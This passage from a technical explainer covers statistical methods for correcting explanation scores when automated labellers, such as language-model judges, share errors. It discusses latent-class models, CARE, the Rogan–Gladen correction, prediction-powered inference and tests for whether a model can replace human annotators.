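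| Either model | Se at least 0.90, Sp at least 0.35 | 0–0.71 |
| Either model | Se at least 0.90, Sp at least 0.94 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Person | Se at least 0.85, Sp at least 0.99 | 0.07–0.10 |

The third row excludes the true value because its assumption is false. The models' specificity is 0.945 over the whole dataset but only 0.40 on active images, so an accuracy check has to use the same kind of images as the score does.

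With several labellers, the true value must lie where their ranges overlap, however closely their errors are related. If the ranges don't overlap, at least one assumption is wrong. Here the person's range is far from the range in the third row, which would reveal the mistake. The latent-class model instead resolved the same conflict with a lower estimate of the person's accuracy.

The paper applies the method to 1,000 chatbot responses, 65% of which experts judged toxic. GPT-4's labels and measured error rates gave a range of 0.50 to 0.71. Adding labels from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 didn't narrow this range. Keeping only the number of "toxic" votes would have given 0.35 to 0.73. Allowing for uncertainty in the measured error rates widened GPT-4's range to 0.47 to 0.74.

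### Modelling what the labellers share

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate the truth from the labellers' shared biases without any true labels. They treat each language-model judge's score as a mixture of true quality and hidden influences that affect several judges, such as a preference for long answers.

CARE starts from the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix, which measures how closely two judges are linked after allowing for all the others. It splits this matrix into two parts, one for links between a few pairs of judges and one for a small number of hidden factors. One version, CARE-SVD, extracts the factors directly from the second part. The other, CARE-Tensor, uses the links to sort the judges into three roughly independent groups, then analyses how the groups vary together.

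The table shows the share of correct labels on six collections of comments and answer pairs.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.517 | 0.546 | 0.580 | 0.564 |
| CivilComments | 0.691 | 0.735 | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| PKU, better answer | 0.701 | 0.551 | 0.691 | 0.779 |
| PKU, safer answer | 0.698 | 0.548 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| SHP | 0.626 | 0.612 | 0.543 | 0.695 |
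| Summarize | 0.600 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.814 |

CARE-Tensor beat both majority vote and Dawid–Skene on every dataset. CARE-SVD was the best of the four on two datasets but did worse than majority vote on three. Dawid–Skene did about 15 points worse than majority vote on the PKU data, as we would expect if it treated a shared bias as the truth.

After finding the factors, CARE by default treats the one behind the strongest shared variation as quality, on the assumption that biases are weaker or affect fewer judges. For a panel of similar image–text models labelling ducks, the strongest factor could easily be "looks like a place for ducks", which CARE would then mistake for quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings where the assumption may fail.

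Kohli doubts that such methods can achieve much. On the sentence pairs, Dawid–Skene was less accurate than majority vote (70.7% against 72.0%). Across four datasets, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and independent judges, even when they could use the correct answers to set the weights. Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit, because errors are almost as correlated across model families as within them.

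This argument seems too strong. Kohli didn't test CARE, which doesn't need the correlations to follow family lines. Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that the pattern of agreement can carry information that a weighted vote misses. In their extreme case, which real labellers are unlikely to match, every judge answers "yes" half the time whatever the true label, but the judges tend to agree when the label is positive and not when it is negative. A vote is then useless, while a rule based on the amount of agreement becomes almost perfect as the number of judges grows.

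### Choosing labellers and checking their independence

Shared errors are hard to remove afterwards, so it makes sense to choose labellers that are unlikely to share them. Changing the prompts does little to help. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, left Kohli's panel at about 2.2 effective votes, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9.

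Using labellers from different model families reduces shared errors more in some studies than in others. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models in different families. But each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs combined models from different families, and Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40).

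Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were much less accurate. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models in the table above. On a second dataset, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

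For images, a panel could combine an image–text model, a detector that has to draw a box around the object, and a person. Models from the same family can vote among themselves first, with the result counting as one vote on the panel. Bugaud tested this on questions where a wrong majority had outvoted the best model, and it recovered 18 to 26 percentage points of accuracy. In one of the tests, it lowered accuracy on easy questions by 1.5 points because weak families gained influence.

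The explainer and the scorer need the same care. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. Likewise, if an explainer wrongly reports ducks on every pond, a scorer from the same model family may confirm the mistake.

Residual correlations offer a partial check on whether labellers err independently. After fitting a latent-class model, we compare the observed rate of agreement between two labellers with the rate predicted by the fitted error rates. This check requires at least four labellers.

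Suppose a second careful person joins the duck panel and also finds 90 of the 100 ducks, independently of the first. The fit still follows the models, because their 546 shared mistakes form a larger pattern than the 100 ducks. It estimates each person's sensitivity at 0.14 and predicts that both will mark "duck" on about 13 images. They both mark it on 81, a clear sign that something is wrong.

But the check flags the wrong pair. The two people appear to share errors, while the two models appear to make none. If the panel had consisted only of models that make the same error, the check would have found no residual correlation. To find out which labellers are wrong, someone has to look at some of the disputed images and check whether they show a duck.

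## Correcting scores with a small set of trusted labels

With a few hundred careful labels, chosen in the right way, we can find out which labellers are wrong and correct the explanation score. The methods come from epidemiology, social science and the evaluation of language models. Below, we propose a way to apply them to features.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

As before, the share q of inputs that a labeller marks is

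q = π · Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that q is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the necessary adjustment. Solving the equation for the prevalence gives

π = (q + Sp − 1) / J

The crowd worker who errs 13% of the time marks 13.74% of the 10,000 pictures as lizards. The correction gives (0.1374 + 0.87 − 1) / 0.74 = 0.01, which matches the true share of lizards, 1%.

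The result is sensitive to the assumed specificity because nearly all of the 13.74% are false positives, which the correction subtracts. A specificity of 0.88 instead of 0.87 would give an estimate of 2.3%, and 0.86 would give −0.4%, which is impossible. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that negative estimates are common and that the simple correction treats the error rates as known exactly.

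In practice the error rates come from trusted labels. Suppose an expert has found m₁ inputs with the concept and m₀ without it, and the cheap labeller has labelled n inputs. The variance of the corrected prevalence is then about

[ q(1−q)/n + (1−π)² · Sp(1−Sp)/m₀ + π² · Se(1−Se)/m₁ ] / J²

With 500 trusted pictures that show no lizard, the 95% interval around the corrected 1% would still extend about 4 percentage points either way.

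*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the same problem. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. By the formula above, about four-fifths of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which was based on only 32 people without HIV.

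The formula also shows which trusted labels help most. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the correction to language-model judges and suggest starting with about ten trusted examples of each kind. The rough error rates from this pilot then determine how to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds. For the lizard worker, the best division would be 99 pictures without a lizard for every picture with one.

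### Correcting active and inactive inputs separately

As with the Hui–Walter method, we can estimate the prevalence separately for active and inactive inputs and rebuild the explanation scores from the results. Let N₁ and N₀ be the numbers of active and inactive inputs, and π₁ and π₀ the corrected shares that have the concept. Then

- score recall = π₁
- score precision = N₁π₁ / (N₁π₁ + N₀π₀)
- IoU = N₁π₁ / (N₁ + N₀π₀)

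Suppose the earlier feature, which was active on 77 pictures of lizards and 23 of other things, is inactive on the other 23 lizard pictures. The crowd worker marks 70 of the 100 active pictures and about 1,304 of the 9,900 inactive ones as lizards. The table shows the scores before correction, after correction with the right specificity, and after correction with a specificity that is slightly too high.

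| Score | Uncorrected | Corrected, Sp = 0.87 | Corrected, Sp = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score recall | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Score precision | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| IoU | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

Score recall hardly changes because lizards are common among the active pictures. Score precision and IoU depend on the few lizards among thousands of inactive pictures. An error of one percentage point in specificity raises the estimated number of those lizards from 23 to 155.

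The calculation assumed the same error rates in both groups. If errors depend on activation, the correction needs separate rates for each group. In the duck example, using the overall specificity of 0.945 gives a score recall of 0.61 for "duck", while using the specificity on active images, 0.40, gives the true value of 0.09. The overall specificity also gives a share of ducks among inactive images of −6%, which is impossible and so shows that something is wrong. With a slightly different labeller, the same mistake might not produce an impossible number.

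Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting two models' scores with shared error rates can make a comparison between them less accurate. A language model judged the answers of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the judge was much worse at assessing its answers (J = 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen). The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed the bias, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

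For a feature, the active and inactive inputs take the place of the two models, so it makes sense to report J separately for each group. Similar values of J don't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate, however. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was compatible with zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

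### Subtracting the average error

There is a simpler approach that needs no error rates. We let the cheap labeller label everything, have an expert label a random sample, measure the average difference between the two on that sample, and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method. For the share of inputs that have a concept, the estimate is

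π̂ = (average of ĉ over all inputs) − (average of ĉ − c over the trusted sample)

This works for any pattern of labeller errors, including misses, false positives, errors that depend on activation, and errors that several labellers share. The expected value of the first average is the labeller's share of positives, and the expected value of the second is the gap between that share and the true share. The trusted inputs must be a random sample from the same collection and must not have been used to train or tune the labeller.

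The 95% interval is

π̂ ± 1.96 · √( var(ĉ − c)/n + var(ĉ)/N )

where n is now the number of trusted labels and N the number of cheap ones. Since N is usually large, the width depends mainly on how much the labeller's error varies from input to input.

For rare concepts, plain subtraction can give a less precise estimate than the trusted labels alone. With 500 trusted labels, the lizard worker's corrected prevalence has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, because the worker's false positives add far more noise than information. Ignoring the worker and counting lizards in the trusted sample gives a standard error of 0.44 points.

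*PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight λ that depends on how good the cheap labels are:

π̂ = (average of c over the trusted sample) + λ · (average of ĉ over all inputs − average of ĉ over the trusted sample)

With λ = 1 this is essentially the plain method, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the automated labels. The best value for the lizard worker is about 0.06. As J approaches zero, so does the best λ, and the estimate comes to depend only on the trusted labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction becomes useless when J is close to zero because it divides by J.

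In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8. Its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points just missed the true value. The error may have arisen because the trusted questions happened to differ from the rest.

The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage when the trusted labels come from a different collection. Lee and colleagues show that it remains valid if the concept is more common in one collection than in the other, as long as the labeller's error rates are the same in both, whereas prediction-powered methods can become biased. For features, however, the whole probing dataset is available from the start, so drawing a random sample is easy. Assuming constant error rates is much riskier than relying on a random sample, so prediction-powered correction seems the better default.

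### Choosing what the experts see

A random sample of 500 pictures contains only about five lizards. As in the crowd study, experts can review informative pictures more often, provided we know each picture's chance of selection. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their version design-based supervised learning. It replaces each label with a corrected one:

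c̃ᵢ = gᵢ + (Rᵢ / pᵢ) · (cᵢ − gᵢ)

Here gᵢ is a prediction of the true label, based on the automated label and anything else known about the input. Rᵢ is 1 if an expert reviewed the input and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability that an expert reviews it. The method splits the data into parts and trains the predictor for each part on expert labels from the others, which keeps the predictions independent of the labels they help to correct.

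Suppose the labeller wrongly marks "duck" (1 instead of 0) on an image that had a 10% chance of review, and we use its label as the prediction. Nine times out of ten, nobody reviews the image and the corrected label stays at 1. One time in ten, an expert labels the image 0 and the corrected label becomes 1 + 10 · (0 − 1) = −9. The average is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−9) = 0, the true label. A single corrected label can be far from the true one, but averages and regressions based on many corrected labels approach the results that true labels would give.

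Every input must have some chance of review, or the experts might never discover the ducks that the labeller missed.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 collections of text. For most of them, the task was to estimate how common a category was from a language model's labels and 100 expert labels. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) of three approaches, in percentage points.

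| Task | Accuracy of the model | Model labels only | Expert labels only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

For emotion, using the model's labels alone gave the smallest typical error, but the 95% intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time, compared with 94% for the combined method. For toxicity, adding the model's labels to the expert labels gave almost no benefit.

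### Correcting the covariance

Prediction-powered inference also covers the slopes of linear regressions, which are closely related to covariances. The following adaptation to explanation scores is derived here.

Let ā be the average activation. Since we know the activation of every input, the covariance between activation and concept is simply the average of (aᵢ − ā) · cᵢ. We can therefore correct it like any other average:

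corrected covariance = (average of (aᵢ − ā) · ĉᵢ over all inputs) − (average of (aᵢ − ā) · (ĉᵢ − cᵢ) over the trusted sample)

The second part estimates the difference between the covariance with the given labels and the covariance with the true ones, including the term that activation-dependent errors add. If inputs have different chances pᵢ of review, each trusted input gets the weight 1/(N · pᵢ) instead of 1/n.

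For "duck", the given labels have a covariance of 0.057 with the feature. The 546 false labels account for 0.049 of this, and subtracting that leaves the true covariance, 0.008. Dividing the corrected covariance by the standard deviation of the activations and by √(π̂(1 − π̂)) gives the correlation, which falls from 0.77 to 0.27. IoU can be corrected in a similar way for a feature that is either active or inactive. The corrected average of aᵢ · cᵢ is 0.009, the feature is active on 10% of images and ducks appear in 1%, so the corrected IoU is 0.009 / (0.10 + 0.01 − 0.009) = 0.09.

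These are long-run averages. With 500 randomly chosen trusted images, the standard error of the covariance would be about 0.009, larger than the covariance itself. If the experts instead reviewed 300 of the 646 images marked "duck" and 200 of the 9,354 others, the standard error would drop to about 0.0009, because all the mistakes are among the marked images.

That figure is somewhat too optimistic because it relies on the example's stipulation that no ducks were missed. If a reviewer checked 200 unmarked images and found no ducks, there could still be up to about 140 missed ducks. A second labeller, or a similarity score like the one that guided the crowd study, can help identify unmarked images that should have a higher chance of review.

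### How much a cheap labeller can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what these methods can achieve. Suppose the true and cheap labels are both yes-or-no and have a correlation of ρ. However many cheap labels there are, no unbiased method that uses a random trusted sample can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than a factor of

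1 / (1 − ρ²)

This ρ equals a perfect feature's correlation with the cheap labels. For the lizard worker it is 0.21, so the factor is 1.05, a saving of about 5%. If half the pictures showed a lizard, ρ would be 0.74 and the factor would be 2.2.

Their main result is that if a judge model is right no more often than the model it evaluates, using it can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed. The same mathematics applies to score recall, with the share of active inputs that have the concept replacing the evaluated model's accuracy. If a feature has a true score recall of 0.9 and the labeller labels 87% of active inputs correctly, the number of trusted labels needed falls by a factor of 1.44.

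Swapping "present" and "absent" does not change ρ², so the twofold limit also holds for rare concepts. The limit applies whenever the labeller is no more accurate than always giving the more common answer. For a concept in 1% of images, a labeller must be right more than 99% of the time to save more than half of the trusted labels.

High accuracy alone is not enough either. A labeller that never reports a lizard is right about 99% of the pictures and saves nothing.

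In experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues usually found savings well below twofold. With yes-or-no verdicts, the only exceptions came from strong models judging a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. The limit will still apply to better models when they judge models as good as themselves, but a labeller with a high ρ for a particular concept can produce large savings.

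The limit assumes that the trusted sample is random, so it doesn't apply to the targeted review of duck images. In that review, 500 expert labels were as useful as roughly 17 times as many labels on randomly chosen images. For rare concepts, a cheap labeller may therefore be more useful for choosing which examples experts review than for supplying labels.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many trusted labels to collect. They reduce to the standard formulas when the automated labels carry no information. For a simple average with many automated labels, the number of trusted labels needed is about 1 − ρ² times the usual number, where ρ is the correlation between the automated and trusted labels. Estimating a score recall of 0.9 to within 0.05 would normally take about 138 trusted labels, and the labeller above would cut this to 96. If the feature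 is active on only 100 images, an expert might as well label them all.

### One trusted sample per concept

An expert's labels for "duck" don't measure the labeller's errors on "water", so a full correction for 1,000 candidate concepts, with 500 trusted labels each, would take 500,000 labels. An expert can label several concepts in one image, but a sample chosen to contain many possible ducks may contain few examples of another rare concept.

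A compromise is to correct the scores of only the leading candidates. A generous shortlist that includes the top-scoring concepts from several labellers reduces the risk of leaving out a correct concept that scored too low with one of them. The final choice should then be scored again on a new trusted sample, because the highest of several noisy scores is more likely to be too high than too low.

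Trusted labels can also be wrong, and the correction then reproduces the experts' mistakes. If an expert finds every lizard but also wrongly reports a lizard in 1% of the other pictures, the corrected prevalence will be about 2% instead of 1%, however large the sample. Two experts who make such mistakes independently would both mislabel only about one of the 9,900 lizard-free pictures. It is therefore worth having two people label each trusted input and discuss any disagreement, although mistakes they share will remain.

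### Can a model replace the human labellers?

Researchers may prefer to check once that a model labels as well as people do and then use its labels without correction. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this that needs at least three human labellers and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model each agree with the remaining people. Because the model is cheaper, it can win a comparison even if its agreement is slightly lower. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

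On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed for colour features, such as a bluish glow, but had trouble with shape features, such as asymmetry or an irregular border. A model that passes for one concept may therefore fail for another in the same images.

The original test requires the same people to label every item, which crowd workers seldom do. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures the change in agreement among the three labels. The model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, allowing for chance.

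Across 20 collections of text, images, audio and video, 18 models passed the test in 71 of 201 model-collection pairs. With the best prompt for each pair, they passed in 95, although trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. About 100 items were often enough. One image collection had reference labels, so the test itself could be checked. Of the nine model-prompt pairs that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate pairs did.

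The test is not very informative when people hardly agree with one another, so Omar and colleagues recommend it only when agreement is at least 0.2, where 0 is the level expected by chance. The crowd workers who rated neuron explanations scored just below 0.2 on a similar scale for one of the two networks.

Even a clear pass leaves the main problems with this kind of labelling unsolved. It shows only that the model is about as good as a typical member of the group, who may be unreliable on rare concepts. A random sample of 100 pictures would also contain too few lizards to reveal that a model misses most of them. Because the test averages over all items, a model could pass it by being reliable on most images and still report ducks on empty water. Running the test separately on active and inactive inputs, with enough positive examples in each set, would make such a failure easier to find.
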